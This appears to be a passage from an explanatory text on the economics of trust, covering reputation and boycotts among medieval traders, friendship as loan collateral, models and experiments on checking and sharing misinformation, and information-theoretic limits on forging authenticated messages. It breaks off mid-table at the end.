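If only the victim refuses to deal with him again, cheating costs him one deal every twenty months, which is worth 0.56 today. If all twenty refuse from the following month, it costs him every later deal, which is worth 19. More generally, a cheat who can make n deals before the boycott starts will cheat in all of them, so honesty pays only if:

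g ≤ δⁿ / (1 − δⁿ)

δ is the value today of a deal next month, which is 0.95 in the example. The kettle seller's premium came from the same calculation, but n is now the number of deals the cheat makes with different people before word of the cheating spreads.

News can also be wrong. Let t be the chance that an act of cheating comes to light, and e the chance that an honest deal leads to a false accusation. If everyone hears an accusation before the next deal and boycotts the accused for good, honesty pays if:

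g ≤ δ(t − e) / (1 − δ(1 − e))

| How news spreads | Largest gain from cheating that a boycott deters |
|---|---|
| Only the victim ever knows | 0.56 |
| Everyone knows after 10 deals | 1.5 |
| Everyone knows after 5 deals | 3.4 |
| Everyone knows before the next deal | 19 |
| The same, but half of all cheating never comes to light | 9.5 |
| The same, but one honest deal in twenty leads to a false accusation | 9.3 |
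| Both kinds of error | 4.4 |

False accusations at a rate of one in twenty do as much damage as missing half of all cheating. At that rate, they cut an honest merchant's expected gains from future trade by about half, so he has less to lose by cheating. If honest people and cheats were equally likely to be accused, the boycott would not deter cheating.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that people who change partners constantly can sustain cooperation even if each knows only their own experience. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone, their victims do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the person who started it. This threat is slow, because the number of cheats can at most double each round, so in a community of 1,000 it takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. It is also easy to trigger by accident. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990),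 in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, report Kandori's judgement that the arrangement is "brittle". Ellison later found versions that survive occasional mistakes if people are patient enough, according to Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023).

In Kandori's other main result, each person has a label, which the community updates after every deal. Milgrom and colleagues analyse such a rule, in which a cheat must let his next partner cheat him once before he returns to good standing. Suppose cheating earns 3 instead of 1, and the victim loses 2. A merchant who cheats gains 2 now but loses 3 in the next deal, where he gets −2 instead of 1. If he accepts this punishment, he gives up 2 but avoids losing 3 in the deal after that. Both honesty and accepting punishment are therefore worthwhile if the next deal is worth at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Partners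 need to know only each other's current standing, not each other's full histories.

Many deals fail although nobody cheated, and outsiders may not be able to tell these failures from those caused by cheating. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models a large community in which a deal succeeds with probability p if both partners are honest and always fails if either cheats. Others see only the successes and failures on a person's record. An honest person who refuses to cooperate with a suspected cheat therefore also gets a failure on their record, so punishment spreads to honest people.

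Suppose eight honest deals in nine succeed. If cheating earns 10 per cent more than honesty, a community of long-lived members can keep 97 per cent of the value of full cooperation. If cheating earns 50 per cent more, the community can keep 56 per cent, and cooperation would collapse completely if deals became any less reliable. With the same 50 per cent gain from cheating, two people who dealt only with each other could keep about 94 per cent. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is best suited to small stakes. The boycott in the table could deter much larger gains from cheating because people who shunned a cheat kept their own good names. A community therefore does better if it can tell a justified refusal from a betrayal.

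### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Letters between them survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, stored papers that might contain the name of God. The traders relied on agents in distant ports, who could run off with the goods or lie about the sale price.

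The economic historian Avner Greif argues that these agents stayed honest mainly because the whole group would hear of any cheating and stop hiring the cheat. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains why merchants who had lost nothing would join in. An agent whom others already shun has less to lose by cheating again, so he is a worse risk for any employer. So if merchants expect each other to shun cheats, each has a selfish reason to do so. If they expect only the victim to react, an agent's past does not affect how much he has to lose, and other merchants can keep hiring him. Greif thinks the Maghribis expected everyone to shun cheats, while the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa expected only the victim to do so, and that the Genoese therefore needed courts more.

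According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, after he was accused of embezzling a Maghribi merchant's money. Abūn complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". In another of Greif's cases, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed the agent money then refused to pay him.

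In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie call Greif's account untenable. They argue that none of his examples shows that an exclusive coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. In their reading, Abūn's accusers spoke in a court of law and charged him with robbing the government. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" could mean any place where people gathered, and that Abūn only feared trouble with the authorities.

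The two sides also disagree about what the lack of lawsuits means. Greif counts at most six court documents about trade disputes among 745 papers in the main collection, although merchants made many agreements with agents. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the synagogue kept papers in Hebrew script, so records from Muslim courts would be missing. Greif answers that legal papers are the largest group of documents found there and that many are in Arabic script. Even a complete record might not settle the matter because, as Greif points out, a court that deterred cheating would hear few cases.

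Greif's comparison with Genoa avoids this problem. About 15 per cent of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns other traders' behaviour. In thousands of letters from one Genoese archive, a historian found none that told outsiders about a deal, although those letters date from the sixteenth century. The Maghribis also rarely used outside agents. By Greif's count, at most 2 per cent of their agents were Muslims, even though Jews and Muslims often did business together in other ways. In Genoa, outsiders handled at least 18 per cent of the value merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. This difference fits Greif's theory, since an outsider who doesn't expect the group to hire him again has less reason to protect his reputation.

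The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Greif accepts that the traders used courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. The historian Jessica Goldberg describes merchants who used both gossip and the law to manage distant agents. There is good evidence that bad news travelled and lost people business, but weaker evidence that this worked without help from the courts.

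### Judges who keep the records

Gossip works less well among strangers. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from much of Europe met at the Champagne fairs in France, where they could not all know how the others had behaved in past deals. A merchant could sell poor goods and leave before anyone noticed. Milgrom and colleagues asked how judges could have helped if they had no power to seize the property of a merchant who had gone home.

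In one model, two traders who meet for the first time can each pay a judge to learn, before trading, whether the other has an unpaid judgment. A victim of cheating can appeal to the judge, at a cost, and the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge then records the unpaid judgment, and future partners will not deal honestly with the cheat.

The system has to make several people act against their immediate interest, and in an example from Milgrom and colleagues it only just succeeds. An honest trade earns 1 and cheating earns 7. Consulting the judge costs a third, leaving two-thirds from each honest trade. If each trade is worth 90 per cent as much as the one before, all future trades are worth a total of 6. The judge sets damages that cost the cheat 6, of which the victim receives 3 because half the value is lost in the transfer.

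Cheating then gains nothing, because the extra 6 goes on damages. The cheat pays because refusing would cost him future trade worth 6, and the victim appeals because the damages of 3 cover the 3 that an appeal costs. Larger damages would not work, because the cheat would give up trading rather than pay them, and victims who expected no payment would not appeal.

Someone also has to pay for checking partners' records. A trader who skips the check saves money and relies on others to keep cheats out. The judge therefore hears appeals only from traders who consulted him first, and a trader who hasn't can expect his partner to cheat him. When the system works, nobody cheats or appeals, so the only cost is a third of each honest trade's profit.

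A judge who keeps the records can also abuse them, for instance by threatening to report an honest trader as a cheat unless the trader pays. Milgrom and colleagues found an equilibrium in which traders refuse such demands, because anyone who pays once can expect to pay again. A judge who makes the threat loses the fee and gains nothing. They thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide real judgments, the problem Strausz studied in certifiers, and they did not solve it.

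Historians have challenged the account of the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced the contracts there. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the story of a separate merchants' law a myth and argues that medieval trade had little need for such a law. Milgrom and colleagues describe their model as a stylisation not set in a particular place, and they report that the fairs' officials imprisoned cheats caught on the spot. The model is therefore better at explaining how a shared record can replace gossip than as a history of Champagne. It also suggests that if a state's officials can seize a cheat's property, traders no longer need to check every partner's record.

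### Friendship as collateral

The merchants in these models lose future deals if they cheat. In *Trust and Social Collateral*, Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009) study people who risk losing friends. In their model, a broken promise destroys the value of a tie, which may come from companionship or future business. Ties can therefore secure a loan as a house secures a mortgage.

Suppose Ann wants to borrow money from Bob, and their friendship is worth 30 to each of them. With only that friendship as security, Bob can safely lend up to 30, because Ann would rather repay than lose the friendship. They have a mutual friend, Cara, whose tie to Ann is worth 50 and whose tie to Bob is worth 20. Cara can vouch for Ann up to 20, the value of her tie to Bob. If Ann doesn't repay the loan, she owes 30 to Bob and 20 to Cara, and Cara owes 20 to Bob. Each would rather pay than lose the friend, so Bob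 can safely lend up to 50.

Cara's strong tie to Ann doesn't let her vouch for more. If Bob lent 60, Ann and Cara could keep the money and split it. They would lose friendships with Bob worth 30 and 20, or 50 in total, and come out 10 ahead.

Karlan and colleagues proved that this reasoning holds in any network. The most that one person can safely lend another is the maximum flow between them, which is the most that could pass from one to the other if each tie were a pipe with a capacity equal to its value. A path can carry only as much as its weakest tie, and separate paths add up. By a theorem that Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956, the maximum flow equals the smallest total value of ties that must be cut to separate the two people. Those are the ties that the borrower and any accomplices would lose by stealing the money.

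| Network | Largest safe loan |
|---|---|
| Ann and Bob's tie of 30 alone | 30 |
| With Cara, whose ties are worth 50 to Ann and 20 to Bob | 50 |
| The same, plus a cousin of Ann's whose tie to her is worth 100 but who has no tie to Bob | 50 |
| The same as the second row, but Cara's tie to Bob is worth 60 | 80 |
| The same as the second row, but Ann could never pay more than 40 in total | 40 |

The cousin gives Bob no extra protection, however angry he would be if Ann stole the money, because she could buy his silence with a share of it. Bob can rely only on people who would lose something if their relationship with him ended.

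Karlan and colleagues use this model to reinterpret Coleman's story of the Norwegian shipowner. The bank in Amsterdam had no connection with the shipowner, but both had a connection with Hambros. They find the same pattern in China, where an intermediary may introduce a buyer to a supplier and promise to cover any loss. If the buyer cheats and nobody compensates the supplier, the intermediary's relationships suffer.

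The model assumes that everyone knows what each tie is worth and sees whether the borrower repaid. Lenders in small neighbourhoods may know nearly this much. In 2005 researchers surveyed 299 households in two poor communities on the northern edge of Lima, Peru. They asked people whom they spent the most time with and whom they had borrowed from in the past year. Nearly half the households had borrowed from people they knew, and the average loan was 76 soles, or about $23.

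Karlan and colleagues measured the value of a tie by the time two people spent together. For each borrower, they compared the friends who had lent money with those who had not. An additional strong path between borrower and friend, whether direct or through someone else, made a loan 2.7 times as likely. A path of medium strength made it 1.4 times as likely, and weak paths had no clear effect. Friends whose direct and indirect ties to the borrower were both stronger than average made 42 per cent of loans, and friends whose ties were both weaker made 14.5 per cent. These shares are not adjusted for the number of friends in each group.

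The evidence that indirect ties matter is fairly good, although the estimated effect of a strong indirect path is about 60 per cent of that of a strong direct one. The evidence that a path's weakest tie determines its effect is thinner than Karlan and colleagues suggest. If the average tie mattered instead, a path with one medium and one strong tie should have had an extra effect of about 0.32 on their scale. They estimated 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, which is consistent with both theories. They also acknowledge that people may spend more time with friends because they have borrowed from them.

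A later experiment by the same team, *Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns* (2011), gives more direct evidence on collateral. Borrowers needed a cosigner, who was responsible for the loan if they did not repay. When the researchers released cosigners from that responsibility, borrowers whose cosigner was a friend repaid less, while other borrowers repaid as much as before. Some borrowers had evidently been repaying to protect a friend. Friends also seem to have cosigned for unreliable borrowers, whereas people who were not friends cosigned only for borrowers they knew to be reliable.

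### Large stakes and small favours

Sociologists have long disagreed about which kind of network serves people best. Coleman stressed closure, in which a person's friends know one another and can act together against a cheat. Mark Granovetter and Ronald Burt stressed loose networks, which reach more people and bring in more information.

Karlan and colleagues show that whether a loose or a dense network is better depends on how much someone needs to borrow. Suppose Ann has two friends and every tie is worth 20. If each friend knows one further person, Ann can borrow up to 20 from any of four people. If the two friends know each other instead, she can borrow up to 40 from either of them but nothing from anyone else. The loose network is better for small favors, such as a ladder or some advice, but she can borrow 30 only in the dense one.

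Dense circles can also sustain favours that no single friendship could. Suppose each friendship is worth 6 and a favour costs 10. If Ann and Bob have no friends in common, Ann will refuse Bob's request, since she saves 10 and loses 6. If both are friends with Cara, refusing Bob would also end Ann's friendship with Cara, because the two would no longer share a friend and neither could count on a favour from the other. Ann would lose 12 to save 10, so she helps Bob.

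Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, studied how people exchange favours when they meet too rarely for any one relationship to sustain the exchange. They looked for networks in which punishment stays local and people would not later agree to waive it. In such networks, any two people who exchange favours must have a friend in common. The simplest examples look like quilts, made up of small groups in which everyone knows everyone else, joined by members they share. They found that ties in 75 Indian villages often had this kind of support. The pattern fits their theory, but it would also arise if people introduced their friends to each other.

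Coleman's example of closure was the wholesale diamond market in New York, where dealers left valuable stones with each other. Most belonged to a community joined by family and religion, and Coleman wrote that a dealer who stole or swapped stones "would lose family, religious and community ties". That would be a far greater loss than future business alone. By the same logic, dealers could not safely entrust nearly as much to a dealer without those ties, even an honest one, so the ties that protect large trades also limit who can take part.

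Closure is easier to achieve in small communities. Karlan and colleagues cite a study of 142 American schools, which found that among students with the same number of friends, those in smaller schools had denser networks. They suggest this may help explain why people in small communities do more volunteering and public work.

The same trade-off affects job recommendations, since a weak candidate may bribe friends for praise, even if the bribe is only being nice to them. In the model of Karlan and colleagues, an employer can believe a recommendation only if the recommenders' ties to the employer are worth more than a weak candidate would gain by getting the job. If a weak candidate gains 40 by passing as a good one, recommenders whose ties to the employer are worth 20 in total are not credible. They would be credible for a job where the same deception gained the candidate 10.

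Loose contacts should therefore be enough for jobs in which skill matters little, while employers filling highly skilled jobs should rely on people they know well. In Granovetter's survey of white-collar workers, published in 1974, fewer than half of the jobs that paid under $10,000 a year came through personal contacts, compared with more than three-quarters of those that paid over $25,000. This is consistent with part of the prediction, but the figures do not show how strong the contacts were, and well-paid people may know more employers.

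## False claims in networks and who bothers to check them

A boycott works because people pass on news about cheats, but they pass on false news the same way. Someone who hears a claim from a friend can check it, repeat it unchecked or ignore it. That choice affects what the next person hears, and the next person usually can't tell whether anyone has checked the claim.

### Checking before sharing

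Cisternas and Vásquez (2022), in *Misinformation in Social Media*, model a platform whose users gain by sharing true news and lose by sharing false news. Let b be the gain, ℓ the loss, t the cost of checking an item, and ψ the share of items in circulation that are false. Users choose as the receiver did in the opening section, except that ψ now depends on what other users do. They prefer sharing an item unchecked to checking it if the expected loss, ψℓ, is less than t, and checking it to ignoring it if the expected gain, (1 − ψ)b, is more than t. Users differ in ℓ, since a reporter who shares a hoax loses more than an anonymous account does.

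A share π of new items is false. Each new item reaches one user, and reaches a second if the first shares it. If a share U of users pass on everything and a share V check first, then:

ψ = π(1 + U) / (1 + U + (1 − π)V)

Users who check pass on only true items, which lowers the share of items in circulation that are false, ψ. Suppose b = 10 and t = 7, and a share ℓ/(ℓ + 70) of users would lose less than ℓ, so half would lose more than 70. If 10 per cent of new items were false and nobody checked, half of all users would find checking worthwhile. But as people start to check, ψ falls, and some of them go back to sharing unchecked. In equilibrium 44 per cent check, and 8 per cent of items in circulation are false. One user's check reduces another's reason to check, as it did when ten people received the same claim.

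If 35 per cent of new items are false, there are three possible equilibria.

| | Nobody checks | Some check | Most check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who check | 0% | 32% | 72% |
| Users who share unchecked | 21% | 25% | 28% |
| Users who ignore the news | 79% | 43% | 0% |
| False items in circulation | 35% | 30% | 26% |
| Average payoff per item | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.53 |

When nobody else checks, a user who pays 7 for a check gets back 6.5 on average, because only 65 per cent of items are worth sharing. When most users check, the average return rises to 7.4. Users' expectations about whether others will check are therefore self-fulfilling. The middle equilibrium is fragile, because if slightly more users checked, the share of false items would fall below 30 per cent and everyone who had been ignoring the news would start checking.

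Fake news producers in the model earn money from views, so they produce the most when the most people share news without checking it. In the table, this happens in the equilibrium with the most checking, because checking makes the news cleaner, which makes it safer for others to share without checking. Cisternas and Vásquez proved that whenever there are several equilibria, users are best off in the one with the most fake news production. The volume of fake news produced is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

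Users still check too little because they ignore the benefit to people who see the news after them. In the example, users as a group would do best if 77 per cent checked, and a subsidy for checking could achieve this.

Lowering the cost of a check from 7 to 6.8 slightly improves the equilibrium in which most users check, but it worsens the middle one, where checking falls from 32 to 18 per cent and false items rise from 30 to 32 per cent of the total. Users in the middle equilibrium are undecided about checking, and at a lower cost they stay undecided only if more of the news is false. Cisternas and Vásquez present this as a warning to platforms, though it matters less if the middle equilibrium rarely lasts. Cutting the cost below 6.5 has a bigger effect, because checking is then worthwhile even if nobody else checks, and only the best of the three equilibria remains.

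Platforms can also filter out fakes before anyone sees them. If a filter caught half of them, users would share more without checking, with unchecked sharing rising from 28 to 39 per cent, but the false share of items in circulation would still fall from 26 to 16 per cent. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar reaction in 2020, when warnings on some false headlines made people more willing to believe and share the headlines without warnings.

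Other models make different assumptions about how checks interact. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), a check is worth more when neighbours check too, so the best-connected people check most. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), receivers check less when they can learn from one another. Cisternas and Vásquez derive both patterns from one set of payoffs. However, their second and third equilibria depend on users differing in what they lose by sharing fakes but not in what they gain by sharing the truth.

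### News quality and the number of contacts

In September 2020 Facebook stopped users of its Messenger service from forwarding a message to more than five people or groups at a time. The limit slows true stories as well as false ones, so it affects how much a publisher earns by getting a story right. Kranton and McAdams (2024), in *Social Connectedness and Information Markets*, study this effect. In their model, producers earn money from views and decide whether to pay for quality, for instance by checking sources. Readers can't observe quality, but each forms an impression of a story, and some readers' impressions are more reliable than others'. They share a story if they think it is more likely to be good than bad.

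Suppose each reader sees a given story directly 10 per cent of the time, and the reliability of impressions is spread evenly from a coin toss to certainty. If a share p of stories is good, readers who see a story share it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if it is good and p² if it is bad. With p at 70 per cent, they share 91 per cent of good stories and 49 per cent of bad ones. A reader who follows d others then sees a story with probability:

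1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × sharing rate)^d

The middle columns of the table use p = 70 per cent. The last column lets producers respond, assuming that a good story costs 0.1375 more to make than a bad one, where 1 is the income from a story that everyone sees. It shows the equilibrium with the most good stories.

| People each reader follows | Readers who see a good story | Readers who see a bad story | Difference | Good stories in equilibrium |
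|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 14% | 4 points | 0% |
| 5 | 44% | 30% | 14 points | 71% |
| 14 | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 80% |
| 40 | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 65% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 0.6 points | 43% |

When readers have few contacts, their approval brings a good story few extra views. As the number of contacts becomes very large, almost everyone follows somebody who was fooled by the bad story, so a producer loses hardly any views by making one. Kranton and McAdams call this the "plight of the crowd". As the number of contacts grows without limit, the only good stories left are from producers who would have made them anyway. Readers can then tell exactly which stories are good from how many of their contacts share them, but few stories are good.

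Misinformation from outsiders can lead ordinary producers to take more care. Suppose 100 producers each publish one story, and 80 of the stories are good. Ten fraudsters then start posting fakes made to look like news. Readers notice that the average story is worse and become stricter. Bad stories lose more views than good ones as a result, so eight more producers decide that good stories are worth producing. Now 88 of the 110 stories are good, which is 80 per cent again.

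This works only up to 25 fraudsters, at which point all 100 producers are making good stories. The example also gives every producer the same cost of making good stories. When costs differ, a little misinformation lowers the share of good stories but raises their number, provided most stories were good to begin with. Enough misinformation drives careful producers out.

Kranton and McAdams also let readers decide how much news to follow directly. The more their contacts follow, the less each reader needs to. If following the news takes a moderate amount of effort, people in a very large network leave so much of it to others that some stories never reach them, and higher quality still brings extra views. Making news easier to follow can therefore lower its quality. The model leaves out producers' reputations, which would give producers more to lose from bad stories and weaken the plight of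 the crowd.

### When a falsehood helps the truth spread

Checking a false claim can also teach people something they would not otherwise have learned. Someone who looks up a rumour about a new disease may find out how people really catch it. In *Optimal verification of (mis)information in networks* (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2026), Merlino and Tabasso asked what this means for a government or charity that wants as many people as possible to know the truth.

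In one model, a true and a false message spread by word of mouth, and each person leans towards one of them. People who do not check believe the message they lean towards and ignore the other. People who check learn the truth whichever message they heard. Everyone passes on what they believe until they forget it.

Suppose 30 per cent of people lean towards the truth, and each informed person tells two others on average before forgetting. If a share α of people check, the share who believe the falsehood is 0.7(1 − α) − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Once the falsehood has died out, the share who know the truth is 0.7α − 0.2. While it survives, that share has to be calculated numerically.

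| People who check | Believe the falsehood | Know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% | 7% |
| 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 39% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 0% | 15% |

When 20 per cent of people check claims, the falsehood prompts them to look up the truth. At 29 per cent, there is enough checking to wipe out the falsehood, but without the falsehood to prompt checking, the truth barely survives. It can then spread only if more than half the population accepts it on hearing it, and the checkers and those who already lean towards it only just make up half.

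A planner with enough money to get 35 per cent of people to check should therefore spend only enough to get 20 per cent to check. That would leave 7 per cent knowing the truth, compared with 4.5 per cent if the planner spent everything. Planners who can afford less than 20 per cent or more than 39 per cent should spend all they have.

The result holds only if people talk little about the subject. In this example it disappears once each informed person tells more than about 2.8 others, because the truth then spreads well enough without help. Merlino and Tabasso have in mind the early years of AIDS, when stigma kept people from discussing HIV. They also assume that believing the falsehood is no worse than knowing nothing, which is a poor assumption for some rumours, such as the claim that drinking methanol protects against COVID-19. If the harm is large enough, the planner should spend everything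 on checking.

Merlino and Tabasso's result also requires people to ignore unchecked messages they don't like. The earlier model in *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, 2023) assumes that such messages provoke people into spreading their own view instead. More checking then always increases the number of people who know the truth. Real people do some of each, and Merlino and Tabasso show that their result still holds if enough of them ignore such messages.

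### Passing on a profitable lie

All three models assume that people stop spreading a claim once they know it is false. Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera (2021) tested this in *Web of lies*, using a game in which players could earn more by lying. They recruited 2,177 people online and assigned them to nine versions of the game. In the basic version, the first of three players drew a number from 1 to 30 and reported a number to the second player, who reported one to the third. Each player then earned 5 cents for every point in the third player's report. Players were told that the final report should match the number drawn, but any of them could exaggerate.

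In one version, the third player had an 80 per cent chance of seeing the true number before reporting. In another, the third player could see it for free by clicking a button.

| | No checking | Number shown by chance | Number shown on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number drawn | 10.6 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| First player's report | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Second player's report | 18.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |
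| Final exaggeration | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Third players who saw the number | 0% | 75% | 89% |

Groups whose third player could choose to check lied 22 percentage points less often than groups with no checking. Their lies were also smaller, but that difference was only marginally significant. Letting chance decide whether the number was shown had no clear effect. Even when third players could choose to check, and nearly nine in ten knew the truth, the average group still overstated its number by 7.7. First players exaggerated about as much whether or not the third player could check.

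Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera then tried to make lying more uncomfortable. In two versions they added one or two passive victims, who lost 5 cents for every point of exaggeration, but people lied just as much as before. In three others they removed the second player, so the last player could tell who had lied. Without checking, first players exaggerated by 2.6 points on average instead of 4.8. Both kinds of checking reduced the share of groups that lied. In a ninth version, with two players and a victim, people were no more honest than in the same game without the victim.

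A shorter chain also has fewer people who can add to the lie, so shame may not explain all of the improvement in the groups' final reports. The first players exaggerated less, which is better evidence of shame, although the drop was only marginally significant. This result fits the logic of a boycott, which works only if people know who cheated.

Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera conclude that people behave more honestly when they choose to look for the truth. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because a clear effect in one version and an unclear one in another do not prove that the effects differ. In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European elections. Sharing fell by about 45 per cent whether users had to see a fact-check or could choose to see one. The results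 may differ from those in *Web of lies* because these users earned nothing by spreading the claims.

*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment, run on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections, on why measures against false news work. It estimates that they reduce sharing by reminding users of their reputations and by making it more trouble to share. Changes in what users believed to be true had a negligible effect, even when the measure was a fact-check. The most effective measure was making users aware of misinformation beforehand.

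These findings support the assumption that sharing a falsehood has a cost for the person who shares it, at least when others can see who did it. They fit less well with the idea that people share more carefully when they think the news has got worse, which is how outside misinformation improves ordinary producers' work in Kranton and McAdams's model. Cisternas and Vásquez cite research showing that untrustworthy websites make their money mainly from clicks, so it is reasonable to assume that views drive production. Rentschler and Samad (2025), in *Reducing misinformation on social media*, have begun to study producers in experiments that test independent fact-checking and competition between media firms.

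The more surprising predictions have less evidence. Players in Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera's experiment checked for free, and neither that experiment nor Henry and colleagues' varied how much of the surrounding news was false, so neither shows whether checking leads to more checking. Testing how connectedness affects quality would mean changing how many people readers follow and waiting for publishers to respond. Merlino and Tabasso say it is still an open empirical question whether more checking raises or lowers the number of people who know the truth.

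## Forgery and checking measured in bits and computation

People usually have to judge an online claim by its content. If the sender and receiver have agreed on a secret beforehand, the receiver can instead check who sent the message, and information theory sets exact limits on how well such a check can work. The theory measures a secret in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A forger missing 20 bits therefore has to guess among 2^20 possibilities, or about a million.

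### How much secret a message needs

Suppose a head office will send a branch one of two orders, "pay" or "do not pay". The two offices pick a random 20-bit code for each order in advance, and the branch obeys an order only if it arrives with the right code. The two codes together make up a 40-bit secret key.

In an impersonation attack, the forger sends "pay" before the head office has sent anything, with about one chance in a million of guessing the code. In a substitution attack, the forger intercepts a genuine "do not pay" and replaces it with "pay". The intercepted code doesn't help the forger guess the code for "pay", so the chance is again about one in a million. If the offices used a single 20-bit code for both orders, impersonation would be just as hard, but a forger who intercepted either order could attach its code to the other and always succeed.

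Gustavus Simmons, who developed authentication theory in the 1980s, proved that every scheme faces this trade-off. Lecture slides by Johansson, of Lund University, give his two limits as:

chance of impersonation ≥ 2^(−I)

chance of substitution ≥ 2^(−R)

I is the information that a message carries about the key, and R is what someone who has seen the message still doesn't know about the key. Together they add up to the whole key. With separate codes, I and R are both 20 bits, and with a single code I is 20 bits and R is zero. Keeping the chance of success below one in a million for both of the forger's attacks therefore takes about 40 bits. Lai (2009) explains in *Authentication over Noisy Channels* that a message must contain a good deal of information about the key to convince the receiver, and that the information it reveals no longer protects against substitution. *Inner Bound for the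 Capacity Region of Noisy Channels* (2018) states that even with the best split, the forger's better attack succeeds with a probability of at least 2^(−half the key's length).

*Authentication theory and hypothesis testing* (Maurer, 2000) derives these limits by treating the receiver's task as a hypothesis test, in which the receiver decides whether a message came from someone who knows the key. A forger can always pick a message at random, with the same frequencies as genuine ones. Such a forgery differs from a genuine message only in having no connection with the key. The quantity I measures how closely genuine messages are tied to the key, which is all the evidence the receiver has. A receiver who never rejects a genuine message must accept at least a share 2^(−I) of these forgeries.

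Maurer's version also covers a series of messages under one key. Each message uses up part of the key, so keeping the chance of each forgery below one in a million while the offices exchange ten messages takes 11 × 20 = 220 bits. These figures are the minimum for any scheme, and a particular scheme may be easier to cheat. Johannesson and Sgarro, in *Strengthening Simmons' Bound on Impersonation*, showed that the lower limit on the chance of impersonation can be raised. None of the limits depends on the speed of the forger's computer.

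### How many bits deter a forger

The right number of bits depends on what the forger stands to gain. If a forgery is worth G and each attempt costs k, one guess at an n-bit code brings in G/2^n on average. Guessing stops being worthwhile when that is no more than k, which gives:

n ≥ log₂(G/k)

If a forger can win $1 million and each attempt costs $1, a code needs about 20 bits to make guessing unprofitable. A forger who can keep trying and rule out each failed guess will find the code halfway through the list on average, so the code then needs one more bit.

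The cost of an attempt includes any penalty the forger risks. If each failed guess brings an average fine of $1,000, a 10-bit code is enough to protect the same prize. But if the forger can test a trillion guesses per dollar on a computer, the code needs 60 bits.

Each extra bit in a secret code doubles the forger's work and barely adds to the honest users' work. Doubling the prize for forgery therefore requires only one more bit, and a prize a thousand times larger requires ten, so honest users can protect very large sums with little extra computation. In Spence's model, by contrast, students must spend twice as much on education when the wage premium doubles.

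### What a signature establishes

Shared codes have two drawbacks. The parties have to agree on the key in advance, and the receiver also knows the key, so a branch that produced a coded order in court could have written the order itself.

Digital signatures avoid both problems with a pair of mathematically related keys. The sender signs with a private key that nobody else knows, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a Bitcoin payment, the signature also covers the recipient and the amount. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) compares this to signing a cheque and then signing the seal of its envelope.

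An ordinary computer can check a signature almost instantly, but forging one means finding the private key. A forger with unlimited computing power could work it out from the public key. Signatures are secure only because this takes too much computation, whereas the branch's codes are secure against any computer. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but trying every possibility would take far too long. Budish estimates that breaking SHA-256, a scrambling function that Bitcoin relies on, by brute force would take about 10^77 calculations. A trillion times the computing power of Amazon's cloud business, running for the age of the universe, would complete about 10^45.

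A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but that person may have stolen the key. If the message names a bank as the signer, the reader also needs someone trustworthy to have certified that the key belongs to that bank. The message itself may still be false. If a dealer signs a statement that a car is excellent, the signature makes the dealer's words almost impossible to forge but does not by itself deter the dealer from lying. The dealer can't plausibly deny making the statement, but this helps the buyer only if a court or other customers would punish the lie.

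### Paying for attention

Checking whether a message is true usually takes attention, and receivers can vary how much they give. The economist Christopher Sims proposed measuring attention in bits too. In his theory of rational inattention, people can learn anything they like, but each bit of uncertainty they remove takes attention, so they choose how much to learn and which mistakes to risk.

The economist Daniel Martin applied this theory to buyers who can see a product's price without effort but have to pay attention to judge its quality. He found an equilibrium in which sellers of good products charge a high price and sellers of bad products sometimes do the same.

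For example, suppose a good product is worth 120 to a buyer, a bad one is worth 20, and neither costs anything to make. The seller of a bad product can charge 20 and be sure of a sale, or charge 100 and risk not selling. The two prices earn the same on average if buyers accept a bad product at 100 one time in five. As in the inspection game, buyers settle at the rate that makes the seller indifferent between the two prices, however much effort attention takes.

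The theory also predicts how often they accept good ones. If attention costs c per bit, then:

odds of accepting a good product = odds of accepting a bad one × 2^(D/c)

D is the difference between the buyer's payoff from a good product and from a bad one, here 20 − (−80) = 100. When checking costs 20 per bit, the odds of buying are 1 to 4 if the product is bad and 8 to 1 if it is good.

| Cost of attention per bit | Bad products accepted at 100 | Good products accepted at 100 | False-claim rate at 100 |
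|---|---|---|---|
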